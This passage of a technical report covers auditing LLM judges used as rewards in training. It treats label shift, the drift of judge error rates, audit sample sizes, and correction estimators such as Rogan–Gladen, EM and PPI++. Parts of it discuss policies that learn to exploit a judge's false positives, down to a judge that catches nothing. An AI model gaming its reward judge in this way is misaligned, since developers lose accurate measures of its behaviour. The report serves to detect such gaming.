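$$\mathrm{KL}_{x,y} = \mathrm{KL}_{y} + \mathrm{KL}_{x \mid y} = \mathrm{KL}_{x} + \mathrm{KL}_{y \mid x}.$$

If $x$ is simply the judge's verdict, the running example gives these values:

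| Part of the change | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, $\mathrm{KL}_y$ | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Error rates, $\mathrm{KL}_{x \mid y}$ | 0 | 0.15 |
| Acceptance rate, $\mathrm{KL}_x$ | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Predictive values, $\mathrm{KL}_{y \mid x}$ | 0.21 | 0 |

To test for label shift, DetectShift shuffles the "old" and "new" tags among responses with the same label and recalculates the statistic many times. If the responses within each class have not changed, the original statistic should look like the shuffled ones. The test's false-alarm rate holds for any set of features, as long as the labels are discrete. The test for $y$ given $x$ is less dependable because it replaces the new labels with random draws from a fitted model of the label given the features, so its false-alarm rate is only as reliable as that model. With a pass/fail judge, the developer can avoid the model by shuffling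 tags among responses with the same verdict.

With text embeddings as $x$, DetectShift can also detect changes that the judge's verdict does not reflect, including harmless changes of style.

### How many labels

In the case A audit, the 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 0.04 to 0.21. Four hundred labels are therefore enough to rule out the rate of 0.39 in case B, but not a doubling to 0.20. An audit that finds "no significant change" may be too small, so the developer should decide before the audit how large a change would matter.

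For two samples of equal size, the number of unacceptable responses needed in each to tell a false-positive rate of 0.10 from one of 0.20, with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2 \times 0.15 \times 0.85} + 0.84\sqrt{0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.20 \times 0.80}\right)^2}{(0.20 - 0.10)^2} \approx 200.$$

As the policy improves, the developer needs more labels to check the judge's false-positive rate, because that rate is measured on unacceptable responses and these become rarer. At the start of the run, 70% of responses are unacceptable, so about 285 random labels will include 200 of them. When the base rate of acceptable responses reaches 0.81, the developer needs about 1,050 labels to find 200 unacceptable ones, and at 0.95 the developer needs 4,000.

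Stratifying by verdict can raise or lower the number of labels needed. To estimate the false-positive rate late in the run, most labels should go to accepted responses, because only about one in 40 of them is a false positive. A sample with seven accepted responses for every rejected one needs about 850 labels, compared with 1,050 for random sampling and about 1,300 for an equal split. For the true-positive rate, an equal split needs only about a third as many labels as random sampling, because the acceptable responses that the judge misses are concentrated among the rejected ones.

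Telling case A from case B takes far fewer labels. When the judge accepts 75% of responses, 32% of the rejected ones are acceptable in case A and 5% in case B. About 30 labelled rejections from each period are usually enough to detect a difference that large. A developer could start with a small, equally split audit and run a larger one, mostly of accepted responses, only if the first doesn't rule out label shift.

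More elaborate sampling does not always help. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Jiapeng Li (2026) simulated audits that compared successive versions of coding agents on the same tasks, with software tests as the true labels. With 80 labelled tasks, the 95% interval for the difference in success rate was 14.9 points wide using the labels alone and 14.2 using the labels and the judge's verdicts together. Oversampling tasks on which the judge gave the two versions different verdicts produced an interval 15.0 points wide. The combined intervals were overconfident in very small audits. They contained the true difference 89.5% of the time with 20 tasks, compared with 94.4% with 160.

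### Testing whether a calibration carries over

A developer who only wants to know whether the old calibration still gives the right average needs fewer labels. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, use a small labelled sample from a base policy to fit a function $f$ that converts the judge's score $S$ into the expected label $Y$. For each new policy, they label a few more outputs (they recommend 50 to 200) and test whether the average residual, $Y - f(S)$, is zero. If it isn't, the developer should recalibrate or stop reporting absolute scores for that policy.

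If $f$ is the running judge's old probabilities, the average residual would be about +0.20 in case A, zero in case B and −0.16 in the earlier example of case C. With 50 random labels, the standard error in case A is about 0.04, so the test would almost certainly detect the change. A positive residual means that the policy is better than the old calibration implies, and a negative residual means that it is worse.

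But errors can cancel and leave a residual of zero. Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge that their test does not cover subgroups or extreme scores, and suggest testing each tenth of the score range separately. With a pass/fail judge, testing accepted and rejected responses separately amounts to checking the two predictive values.

Their main experiment used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. The base policy was Llama 3.3 70B. The other four policies were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a policy designed to give poor, confusing answers. A cheap judge, GPT-4.1 nano, scored every response, and GPT-5 supplied the reference scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

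The calibration from the base policy worked for the first three of those policies. It failed for the unhelpful one, where the average residual was −0.31, meaning the calibrated judge overrated that policy's answers by almost a third of the scale on average. The unhelpful policy still ranked last, which shows that a ranking can be correct even when the scores are too inaccurate to use.

Ordinary confidence intervals were also misleading in the experiment. Landesberg and Narayan calculated 95% intervals from the raw judge scores in 50 repetitions, and none contained the true value. These intervals account for the limited number of responses but not for the judge's bias, so more responses only narrow them around the wrong value. Calibrating the scores but treating the calibration as exact raised coverage to between 15% and 52%. Refitting the calibration on resampled data and adding a correction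 based on the residuals raised it to about 95%.

They also tried to avoid generating new responses by using importance sampling, which reweights old responses by how much more likely the new policy is than the old one to write them. This ranked pairs of policies correctly 38% of the time before they stabilized the weights and 47% afterwards, about as good as guessing. Stabilization raised the effective sample size above 80% of the actual one, but it did not fix the poor coverage. For the three policies that differed from the base, only 19% to 49% of the base policy's responses fell in the region where the new policy's typical responses lie. No weighting can recover information about responses that the old policy hardly ever wrote. The probabilities used to compute the weights were also unreliable. Even the copy of the base policy had an effective sample size of 26% before stabilization, when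 it should have been close to 100%.

An audit of a training run should use fresh outputs from the current checkpoint. If an exploit was absent from the calibration set, there are no old examples of it to reweight.

A separate experiment supports the middle rows of the decision table. Landesberg and Narayan changed the class balance of a calibration set of human preferences but kept the test set about 51% positive. When the calibration set was 30% positive, averaging the calibrated scores gave an estimate 14 points too low, while a correction based on fixed error rates was off by less than one point. When the two sets had the same balance, averaging was more precise, with a typical error of 0.9 points compared with 3.2 for the correction.

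These policies had not been trained against the judge, and the one that failed had been designed to perform badly. A policy that has learned to exploit a judge may be harder to detect, especially if the model supplying the reference scores shares the judge's weakness.

### One calibration set for several models

Each checkpoint is in effect a new model, so reusing one set of error rates throughout a run assumes judge invariance: given whether a response is acceptable, the judge's verdict must not depend on which model wrote it. If the rates have changed, the Rogan–Gladen formula, which converts an acceptance rate into a base rate, has a bias of

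$$\frac{\pi\,\Delta\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\Delta\mathrm{FPR}}{J},$$

where $\pi$ is the true base rate now, the numerator contains the changes in the two rates, and $J$ is the old Youden's $J$. At a base rate of 0.81, a rise in the false-positive rate from 0.10 to 0.20 makes the estimate 2.4 points too high for the running judge. With a judge whose $J$ was only 0.2, a rise of the same size would cause an error of 9.5 points.

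In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler measured this effect on two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answering exam questions. The judges saw each model's reasoning but not its final answer. On biology questions, one judge had a $J$ of 0.53 for Qwen's responses and 0.18 for Gemma's. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the uncorrected scores put it 11.5 points behind. Correcting the scores with error rates measured only on Qwen widened the gap to 21.8 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

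Fiedler recommends measuring $J$ separately for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, that is a strong warning against sharing a calibration set, but an interval that includes zero is only weak evidence for sharing one. On math questions, the intervals included zero for both judges, and the models were within 0.3 points of each other. Sharing the calibration still put Gemma significantly behind, by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other. The check also requires labels for both models, which cancels much of the saving from sharing.

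Jiapeng Li found a similar problem in 35 publicly released versions of a coding agent, each running on a different model or configuration. Three fixed judges read each version's patches for 250 software issues. The judges' false-positive rates varied between versions, from 2% to 69% for the judge GPT-6 Sol, and were higher for more capable versions, even on issues where both the stronger and the weaker agent had failed. When Li corrected each new version's score with its predecessor's error rates, the average error in the estimated improvement rose from 3.8 points to 19.5, and the estimate got worse in 59 of 60 comparisons. Some of the increase came from sampling noise, which a small $J$ also magnifies. But for simulated judges with the same accuracy and no preference between versions, the error rose by a factor of at most about 1.7 on average, compared with 5.2 for the real judges.

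Successive checkpoints of one run are probably more alike than these releases, so their error rates may change less from one to the next, though the changes can add up over a whole run. Sharing a calibration set is safest between checkpoints whose error rates were similar in recent audits, and with a judge whose $J$ is high.

### When the audit labels are wrong

Random labelling mistakes can make label shift look like case B. Suppose annotators mislabel 5% of the responses in each class throughout the run, independently of the judge. At a base rate of 0.30, the running judge's measured true- and false-positive rates are 0.81 and 0.12. When the base rate rises to 0.81, they become 0.89 and 0.25, although neither the judge nor the annotators have changed. The false-positive rate rises because acceptable responses now outnumber unacceptable ones by more than four to one, so the 5% of them that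 annotators mislabel make up 18% of everything labelled unacceptable. The judge accepts most of these mislabelled responses, and each one it accepts counts as a false positive.

Having two people label each response, with a third settling disagreements, removes many of these mistakes. Rechecking only the labels that contradict the judge takes less work but is biased, because it misses labels that wrongly agree with the judge. Jiapeng Li rechecked both labels that contradicted the judges and labels that agreed with them, using GPT-5.5 as an adjudicator that could see the official fix but neither the test results nor the verdicts. The adjudicator disputed 23% of the failed patches that most judges had accepted and 49% of the successful patches that most had rejected. Where the tests and all the judges agreed, it disputed only 3%. Adjusting for these disputes lowered the judges' average false-positive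 rates by two to four points, and the link with capability remained. The adjudicator may have been wrong too, but the pattern suggests that label errors are concentrated in the responses that determine a judge's measured error rates.

Annotators can also become stricter or more lenient over time. The old responses mixed into the audit reveal this, since any systematic change in their labels must come from the labelling. *Who Drifted* (Yitao Li, 2026) uses the same idea to monitor a judge by having it repeatedly rescore a fixed set of human-labelled responses. In all 60 runs, the method detected when one Gemini version replaced another and attributed the change to the judge. But a fixed set can only reveal changes in the scorer, so it won't show whether the policy has learned a new exploit.

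If the rubric changes, the developer should relabel the calibration set under the new rubric before comparing anything. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a protocol for researchers who use language models to code texts, treats the audit set as a new version even after a label is corrected. Researchers following the protocol give each version its own identifier, discard comparisons with earlier versions and set the acceptable amount of drift in advance.

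The judge and the annotators may have been using different rubrics from the start. In another part of the study by Jiapeng Li, judges assessed customer-service conversations, and the reference label depended only on whether the agent left the database in the right state. However, the written policy told agents not to call a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often did both. GPT-6 Sol, acting as a judge, rejected 350 of Claude's successful conversations and cited that rule in about a third of its explanations. On retail tasks, it rated GPT-4o 17.8 points higher than Claude, although GPT-4o was 9.0 points worse by the reference label. The judge's "errors" were partly a disagreement about what counts as success, which more labels under the same reference rule would not settle.

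A stronger model used in place of human annotators may make the same mistakes as the judge. In case C, if the exploit also fooled the stronger model, the audit would give a base rate of 0.74 instead of the true 0.54, and 84% of accepted responses would seem acceptable instead of 62%. The results would look close to case B, so the developer would keep using the old calibration.

Judges often make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The correlations were stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items; if their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. A more expensive model may not help, since *Decision Models vs.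 LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, the commercial judge described earlier, even when they reasoned at length.

A reference model's bias can also change as the policy improves. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges overrate models weaker than themselves, because they accept wrong answers they would have given too, and underrate stronger ones. A policy that overtakes its reference model during training could therefore appear to stop improving.

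Human labels on a random sample of the audited items protect against this. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines several judges with human labels on 5% to 15% of items, and its confidence intervals remain valid however often the developer checks them. They stayed valid even in experiments where all the judges were made to fail together on about 8% of the items. The intervals are valid because the developer chooses items for human labelling at random, and the judges' accuracy affects only how many human labels are needed.

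## Estimating the new base rate

If an audit shows that the judge's error rates have not changed, the developer can estimate the base rate at later checkpoints from the judge's verdicts, without new labels. Machine learning researchers call this task quantification. Most quantification methods assume label shift. When that assumption fails, they can give a worse estimate than the uncorrected acceptance rate, and the developer needs a different assumption or new labels.

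### Working back from the acceptance rate

Under label shift, the acceptance rate is $a = \mathrm{FPR} + J\pi$. Solving for the base rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

$$\hat\pi = \frac{a - \mathrm{FPR}}{J}.$$

In case A, where the reward follows the true label, the running judge accepts 74.9% of responses. The estimate is (0.749 − 0.10)/0.8 = 0.81, which is correct.

Lipton and colleagues solve the same problem for any number of classes, in a method they call black-box shift estimation (BBSE). Let $C$ be the calibration set's confusion matrix, written as shares of the whole set, with a row for each verdict and a column for each true label. Let $\mu$ be the current rate of each verdict, and let $w$ be the factor by which each class has grown or shrunk. Then $Cw = \mu$. For the running judge in case A, this is

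$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.27 & 0.07 \\ 0.03 & 0.63 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} w_1 \\ w_0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.749 \\ 0.251 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the solution is $w_1 = 2.70$ and $w_0 = 0.27$. Multiplying these by the old class shares, 0.30 and 0.70, gives new shares of 0.81 and 0.19.

With two classes, BBSE and Rogan–Gladen are the same estimator. The entry 0.27 is the true-positive rate times the old base rate, and 0.07 is the false-positive rate times the old share of unacceptable responses. The old shares cancel with those in $w$, so the first row becomes $\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\pi + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\pi) = a$. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, describes BBSE as a rediscovery of "adjusted classify and count", which Forman published in 2008. The matrix form is useful when a judge sorts responses into more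 than two classes, such as correct, partly correct and wrong.

Lipton and colleagues also bound the error. With $n$ labelled calibration responses, $m$ new unlabelled ones and $k$ classes, they prove that, with high probability,

$$\|\hat w - w\|^2 \le \frac{c}{\sigma_{\min}^2}\left(\frac{\|w\|^2 \log n}{n} + \frac{k \log m}{m}\right),$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of $C$. This value measures the change in the verdict rates for the change in class mix that affects them least. When it is small, some large changes in the class mix hardly alter the verdicts, so a little sampling noise can look like a large shift. For a perfect judge, $\sigma_{\min}$ is the share of the rarest class, which is 0.30 here. It is 0.26 for the running judge and 0.08 for a much weaker judge that accepts 60% of acceptable responses and 40% of unacceptable ones. Because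 the bound divides by the square, it is about twelve times larger for the weak judge.

The bound shows how the error grows, but it is too loose to use for error bars. It applies only when $n$ exceeds $80 \log n / \sigma_{\min}^2$, which is about 10,700 labelled responses for the running judge.

### Error bars, weak judges and silent ones

For a pass/fail judge, Lee and colleagues give a practical formula for the variance, in their paper on reporting judge evaluations:

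$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\pi) \approx \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{a(1-a)}{m} + \frac{(1-\hat\pi)^2\,\mathrm{FPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{n_0} + \frac{\hat\pi^2\,\mathrm{TPR}(1-\mathrm{TPR})}{n_1}\right].$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of acceptable and unacceptable responses in the calibration set. The first term comes from the new verdicts and the other two from the measured error rates.

Suppose the calibration set has 300 acceptable and 700 unacceptable responses, and the judge scores 10,000 independent responses from the case A policy. The running judge's estimate has a standard error of 1.9 percentage points. The weak judge, whose $J$ is 0.2, has a standard error of 11.9 points, so a 95% interval around its estimate of 0.81 covers almost half the possible range. The weak judge would need about 40 times as much data to match the running judge's standard error.

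Scoring more responses would barely improve the estimate even for the judge in the running example, because about 90% of the estimate's variance comes from measuring the true-positive rate on only 300 acceptable responses. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing the calibration labels between the classes. At an acceptance rate of 0.75, the optimal split under this rule is about three acceptable responses per unacceptable one, whereas the original set had more than two unacceptable responses per acceptable one. Splitting 1,000 labels this way would lower the standard error to 1.3 points. Since nobody knows a response's class before labelling it, Lee and colleagues start with a small pilot sample.

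A developer who is going to label current outputs anyway could skip the judge and report the share of those outputs that are acceptable. Lee and colleagues work out when this direct estimate is better than using the same number of labels to measure the judge's error rates and correct for them. For a judge that errs equally often on both classes, the correction has lower variance than the direct estimate only if $J$ is at least 0.71 and the base rate is not too extreme. For the judge in the running example, the base rate must be between 0.17 and 0.83. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons was accurate enough, although one was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. Rogan–Gladen is therefore useful in a training run mainly because one old calibration set can serve many checkpoints, as long as the judge's error rates don't change.

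A classifier that flags nothing cannot be corrected. *Catching One in Five* describes an automated quality gate for a food-ordering agent. The gate passed all 100 conversations in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. With a flag rate of zero, the numerator of the Rogan–Gladen formula is zero or negative, so the estimated defect rate is at most zero. Yet zero flags in 100 would be compatible with a defect rate of about 15% if the gate were known to catch a fifth of defective conversations, and with any rate if it catches none.

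In this case, the gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The judge's quality scores had no effect on it, so its $J$ for quality defects was zero. The judge had noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations in a larger set, so its notes might have supported an estimate even though the gate's verdicts could not. The same problem arises in training when a policy learns to produce only responses that the judge accepts, because the judge's $J$ under the new policy is then zero.

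The true defect rate can remain very uncertain even when a classifier flags a few cases. By the paper's calculation, if a classifier flags 10% of cases and catches about a fifth of the defective ones, the true defect rate could be anywhere from 29% to 56%, depending on the classifier's exact error rates.

### The same formula in the wrong case

In case B, the reward depends on the judge's verdict, and the running judge accepts 83.7% of the new responses. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is (0.837 − 0.10)/0.8 = 0.92, but the true base rate is 0.67. The correction increases the overestimate from 17 to 25 percentage points.

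The judge's old calibrated scores, 0.79 for an acceptance and 0.05 for a rejection, still hold in case B, and averaging them gives

$$0.837 \times 0.794 + 0.163 \times 0.045 = 0.67.$$

The table compares the methods in all three cases. In case C, the policy has also found an exploitable false positive.

| Estimate | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True base rate | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
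| Acceptance rate, uncorrected | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Rogan–Gladen or BBSE | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Average of calibrated scores | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

Each assumption gives the right answer in its own case, but neither does in case C. Computing both estimates is still useful because the gap between them shows how much the answer depends on the assumption. At an acceptance rate of 0.75, they differ by 20 points, which is probably enough to justify a small audit.

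An estimate outside the range from 0 to 1 is a useful warning. If the penalty in case B were half as strong, the judge would accept 98% of responses and the formula would give a base rate of 1.10. Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1, but with thousands of responses and a well-measured judge, a result this high means that the error rates have changed. Software that rounds such results down to 1 hides the warning, as does setting negative weights to zero, which is common in BBSE. An estimate within the range can still be wrong, like the plausible-looking 0.92 and 0.96 in the table.

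Under label shift, an uncorrected acceptance rate can be wrong by only a limited amount. *Does quantification without adjustments work?* (2016) shows that the classifier's two error rates limit the error of a raw count. For the judge in the running example, the error is at most 10 percentage points. A developer with an accurate judge and no recent audit therefore gains little by correcting the rate and risks a larger mistake. With an inaccurate judge, the raw rate can be badly wrong, but the correction also magnifies the effect of any change in the error rates.

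### Expectation-maximization

Many judges give a probability as well as a verdict, and an acceptance at 0.99 is stronger evidence than one at 0.55. The 2002 procedure of Saerens and colleagues uses this information. It is an expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which alternates between estimating the unknown labels and estimating the base rate:

1. Start with the old base rate, $\pi_0$, as the current estimate $\pi_t$.
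2. Adjust the judge's probability $s$ for each new response to the current estimate:

$$s_t = \frac{\dfrac{\pi_t}{\pi_0}\,s}{\dfrac{\pi_t}{\pi_0}\,s + \dfrac{1-\pi_t}{1-\pi_0}\,(1-s)}.$$

3. Average the adjusted probabilities. The average is the new estimate, $\pi_{t+1}$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

With the running judge's two calibrated scores, EM's estimates in case A start at 0.30, rise to 0.61, 0.73, 0.78 and 0.80, and converge to 0.81. For a judge with only two scores, EM always converges to the Rogan–Gladen estimate if that estimate lies between 0 and 1, and to the boundary otherwise.

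The first pass simply averages the calibrated scores. In case B, this gives the correct base rate, 0.67, but every further pass moves the estimate further from that value, until the estimate reaches 0.92. Smooth convergence therefore doesn't show that the label shift assumption holds.

*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2020) proves that the likelihood EM maximizes is concave, so EM cannot get stuck at a local peak. But EM relies on the judge's probabilities being calibrated for the original data. Suppose the judge in the running example is overconfident and outputs 0.95 when it accepts and 0.01 when it rejects. Those probabilities would be correct for a judge with a true-positive rate of 0.98 and a false-positive rate of 0.02. EM therefore corrects too little and gives 0.76 in case A instead of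 0.81. Even if nothing had changed since calibration, EM would estimate the base rate at 0.33 instead of 0.30.

Alexandari and colleagues recommend recalibrating the scores on held-out labelled data before running EM. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides the classifier's raw scores by one number, $T$. This can make the classifier less confident, but it often left the average predictions tilted towards some classes. Bias-corrected temperature scaling adds a constant for each class:

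$$p(y=i \mid x) \propto \exp\left(\frac{z_i(x)}{T} + b_i\right),$$

where $z_i$ is the raw score for class $i$. With two classes, this is Platt scaling, a logistic regression on the judge's score.

They also set the starting point, $\pi_0$, to the average calibrated probability on the held-out data instead of the share of acceptable labels there. The EM estimate then stays the same when the base rate has not changed, even if the calibration is slightly off. For the overconfident judge, $\pi_0$ would be 0.33, and the false rise would disappear.

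In experiments on digits, small photographs and retinal scans, EM with bias-corrected calibration estimated label shifts better than BBSE did, and it needed no retraining. This advantage depends on informative probabilities. If a judge gives only pass or fail, EM has no more information to work with than Rogan–Gladen already uses.

### Penalties, matching and incremental updates

Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2019) try to make BBSE less sensitive to noise. Their method, regularized learning under label shifts, adds a penalty for weights far from 1, the value that means no change. This pulls noisy estimates towards the old base rate. If the weak judge's estimate in case A moves halfway from 0.81 back to 0.30, its standard error halves to about 6 points, but the estimate is about 26 points too low on average. The penalty suits small shifts and small samples, but a successful training run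 can produce a large shift. Alexandari and colleagues found that this method also did not generally do better than EM with well-calibrated probabilities.

Garg and colleagues (2020) show that BBSE and EM are both forms of distribution matching. This approach mixes the judge's score distributions for acceptable and unacceptable calibration responses, and finds the proportion that best matches the distribution of new scores. That proportion is the estimated base rate. According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026), the main difference between the two methods in this framework is that BBSE calibrates the classifier through its confusion matrix, while EM relies on a separate calibration step.

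Matching also provides a check that a pass/fail judge cannot. Suppose the running judge divides its acceptances into strong and weak ones. It gives a strong accept to 60% of acceptable responses and 2% of unacceptable ones, and a weak accept to 30% and 8%. In case B, the reward depends only on whether the judge accepts, and the new policy's responses compare with the closest label-shift explanation as follows:

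| Verdict | Observed in case B | Expected under label shift at a base rate of 0.92 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong accept | 48% | 55% |
| Weak accept | 36% | 28% |
| Reject | 16% | 16% |

The base rate was chosen to match the share of rejections, but it misses the share of each kind of acceptance by about 8 points. No other base rate fits all three rows either. With a few thousand independent responses, chance alone would produce a much smaller gap. A pass/fail judge gives only one acceptance rate to match, so some base rate will fit it exactly unless the estimate falls outside the range from 0 to 1.

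Zhang and colleagues propose a different algorithm, LEIP, which counts predicted labels instead of averaging probabilities. It first counts the labels of the classifier's most confident predictions. It then takes the remaining responses from most to least confident, adjusts each one's probabilities to the class mix counted so far, and adds the most likely label to the count. Finally, it adjusts every response's probabilities to the final mix and counts the labels again. Because LEIP uses only the most likely label, the classifier's probabilities can be less accurate than EM requires.

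LEIP consistently beat EM in tests on handwritten digits and small photographs. But it assumes that the classifier is accurate and that its most confident predictions are almost all correct. In case A, a response the judge rejects is more likely to be unacceptable than acceptable, even after adjustment to the true base rate. LEIP would therefore count every rejected response as unacceptable and return the raw acceptance rate, 0.75. Its results on easy images are probably weak evidence of how it would perform with judges that often make mistakes, especially the confident mistakes that exploits produce.

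### Adding fresh labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) avoids the label shift assumption by using a random sample of freshly labelled responses from the current policy. It measures the difference between the judge's acceptance rate and the true base rate in that sample, then subtracts it from the acceptance rate on all the other responses. In case B, the judge accepts 83.7% of responses, and its acceptance rate in the labelled sample is 16.5 points too high, so PPI estimates a base rate of about 67%. PPI is also right on average in cases A and C, because the labels come from the policy the developer wants to measure.

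PPI++ adds a weight, $\lambda$, for the judge's contribution:

$$\hat\pi = \bar y + \lambda\,(a - \bar v).$$

Here $\bar y$ is the share of labelled responses that are acceptable, $\bar v$ is the share of labelled responses that the judge accepts, and $a$ is the share of unlabelled responses that the judge accepts. Setting $\lambda = 0$ ignores the judge, and $\lambda = 1$ gives ordinary PPI.

Suppose that in case A the developer labels 200 responses and finds 158 acceptable. The judge accepts 146 of the same 200 (73%) but 75% of the other responses, so the sample is probably a little worse than average. With the best weight for this judge, 0.64, PPI++ raises the estimate from 79.0% to about 80.3%.

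With 200 fresh labels and verdicts on 10,000 other responses, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| Estimator | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh labels alone | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Rogan–Gladen, with error rates from the fresh labels | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| PPI | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| PPI++ | 1.9 | 2.7 |

In case A, PPI++ makes 200 labels as informative as about 410 labels without a judge. In case B, where the judge's $J$ has fallen to 0.46, the 200 labels are as informative as about 300. Rogan–Gladen does worse than ignoring the judge in case B, even with up-to-date error rates, because it divides by the smaller $J$.

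*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that PPI always has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples when the labelled and unlabelled responses come from the same distribution and the judge is imperfect. For pass/fail labels, PPI++ with the best $\lambda$ has the lowest variance that any standard estimator can achieve. In simulations with a judge that was right 60% of the time on each class, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

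The same paper tests the estimators on human votes between pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Each pair had between 414 and 494 votes, and the experimenters used a tenth of them as labels. The judges' values of $J$ ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. The 90% intervals from PPI++ averaged 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 35 to 44 for PPI and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen.

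Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer Rogan–Gladen, because they consider calibration sets whose base rate differs from that of the new data. In their simulation, the true accuracy is 50% in the test data and varies from 25% to 75% in the calibration data, and only Rogan–Gladen remains unbiased across that range. PPI becomes biased because it subtracts the difference between the acceptance rate and the base rate in the calibration set, and that difference changes with the base rate. In the original calibration set, the judge in the running example had an acceptance rate 4 points above the base rate. Subtracting those 4 points in case A would give 0.749 − 0.04 = 0.71, which is 10 points too low.

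The choice of method therefore depends on which labels the developer has. If they have fresh labels for a random sample of the current checkpoint's outputs, PPI++ is the better choice, and it needs no assumption about the kind of shift. If they have only an old calibration set, Rogan–Gladen is valid under label shift, but PPI is not. If they have already run an audit stratified by the judge's verdict, the weighted estimate from that audit uses the verdicts in much the same way as PPI++, so adding them again gains nothing.

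### Following the base rate through a run

A developer can estimate the base rate at every training step, but each estimate is noisy and the base rate changes during training. Suppose each step produces eight responses to each of 32 prompts, drawn at random from the same pool. If verdicts on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, as before, one step's Rogan–Gladen estimate has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Averaging recent steps reduces the noise, but the average lags behind a rising base rate. If the base rate rises steadily from 0.30 to 0.81 over 300 steps, an average of the last 20 steps has a standard error of 1.8 points and lags by 1.6 points. Averaging the last 100 steps reduces the standard error to 0.8 points but increases the lag to more than 8 points.

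Online label-shift methods choose how far back to average without knowing in advance how fast the base rate will change. In the method of Baby, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Online Label Shift*, each round has three steps:

1. Use BBSE on the new unlabelled data to get a noisy estimate of the class shares.
2. Combine it with earlier estimates, averaging over longer periods when the shares seem stable and shorter ones when they seem to be changing.
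3. Adjust the original classifier's probabilities to the combined estimate.

Researchers judge such methods by their regret, the total extra loss compared with some ideal. Static regret compares the method with the best single choice for the whole period. In the run above, that choice would be an estimate of about 0.55, which is wrong by about 25 points at both ends. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees*, argue that this standard is too weak when the class proportions keep shifting. They use dynamic regret instead, which compares the method with the best choice at each round.

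Baby and colleagues prove that, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the expected dynamic regret over $T$ rounds is at most

$$\frac{K^{1/6}\,T^{2/3}\,V_T^{1/3}}{\sigma^{2/3}} + \frac{\sqrt{KT}}{\sigma}.$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes, and $V_T$ is the sum of all the changes in class shares from one round to the next. This time $\sigma$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of error rates, and it equals $J$ for the running judge. When the base rate rises steadily from 0.30 to 0.81, the share of unacceptable responses falls by the same amount, so $V_T$ is about 1 however many steps the run takes. Spreading that change over ten times as many steps cuts the first term's average per step by a little more than half. Baby and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this dependence on $T$ and $V_T$ in the worst case.

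The bound applies to the average over a long run, so it does not guarantee an accurate estimate at any particular checkpoint. It also assumes that the developer knows the original error rates exactly, or has estimated them from so many labelled examples that the estimation error hardly matters. Averaging over checkpoints cannot remove this calibration error, because every estimate contains the same error. In the earlier example with 1,000 calibration labels, it accounted for most of the variance. If training follows case B, an online method will produce smooth estimates of the wrong base rate.

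In experiments with 1,000 rounds and ten new examples per round, the method helped most when the class mix changed abruptly. On small photographs, the original classifier misclassified 16% of examples, the adapted one 10%, and one given the true class mix 5.4%. The mean squared error of the estimated class shares was 0.17, compared with 0.25 for a moving average over a fixed window. When the mix rose and fell smoothly, both methods had an error of 0.13. Since training usually changes the base rate gradually, a moving average may work about as well.

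### Benchmarks beyond label shift

Most tests of quantification methods create label shift by randomly discarding examples of one class from a labelled data set until the base rate reaches a chosen value. The remaining examples are still typical of their class, so the label shift assumption always holds in these tests. EM won a 2022 quantification competition, but success in such tests does not show that a method will work on the outputs of a trained policy.

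In *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) simulated covariate shift and concept shift as well as label shift, and compared six methods, including raw counts, Rogan–Gladen (under its other name), averaged probabilities and EM. Many methods that handled label shift well were unreliable under other shifts, and none worked well under every kind. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) describes covariate and concept shift as harder cases that often require extra assumptions or knowledge of the subject.

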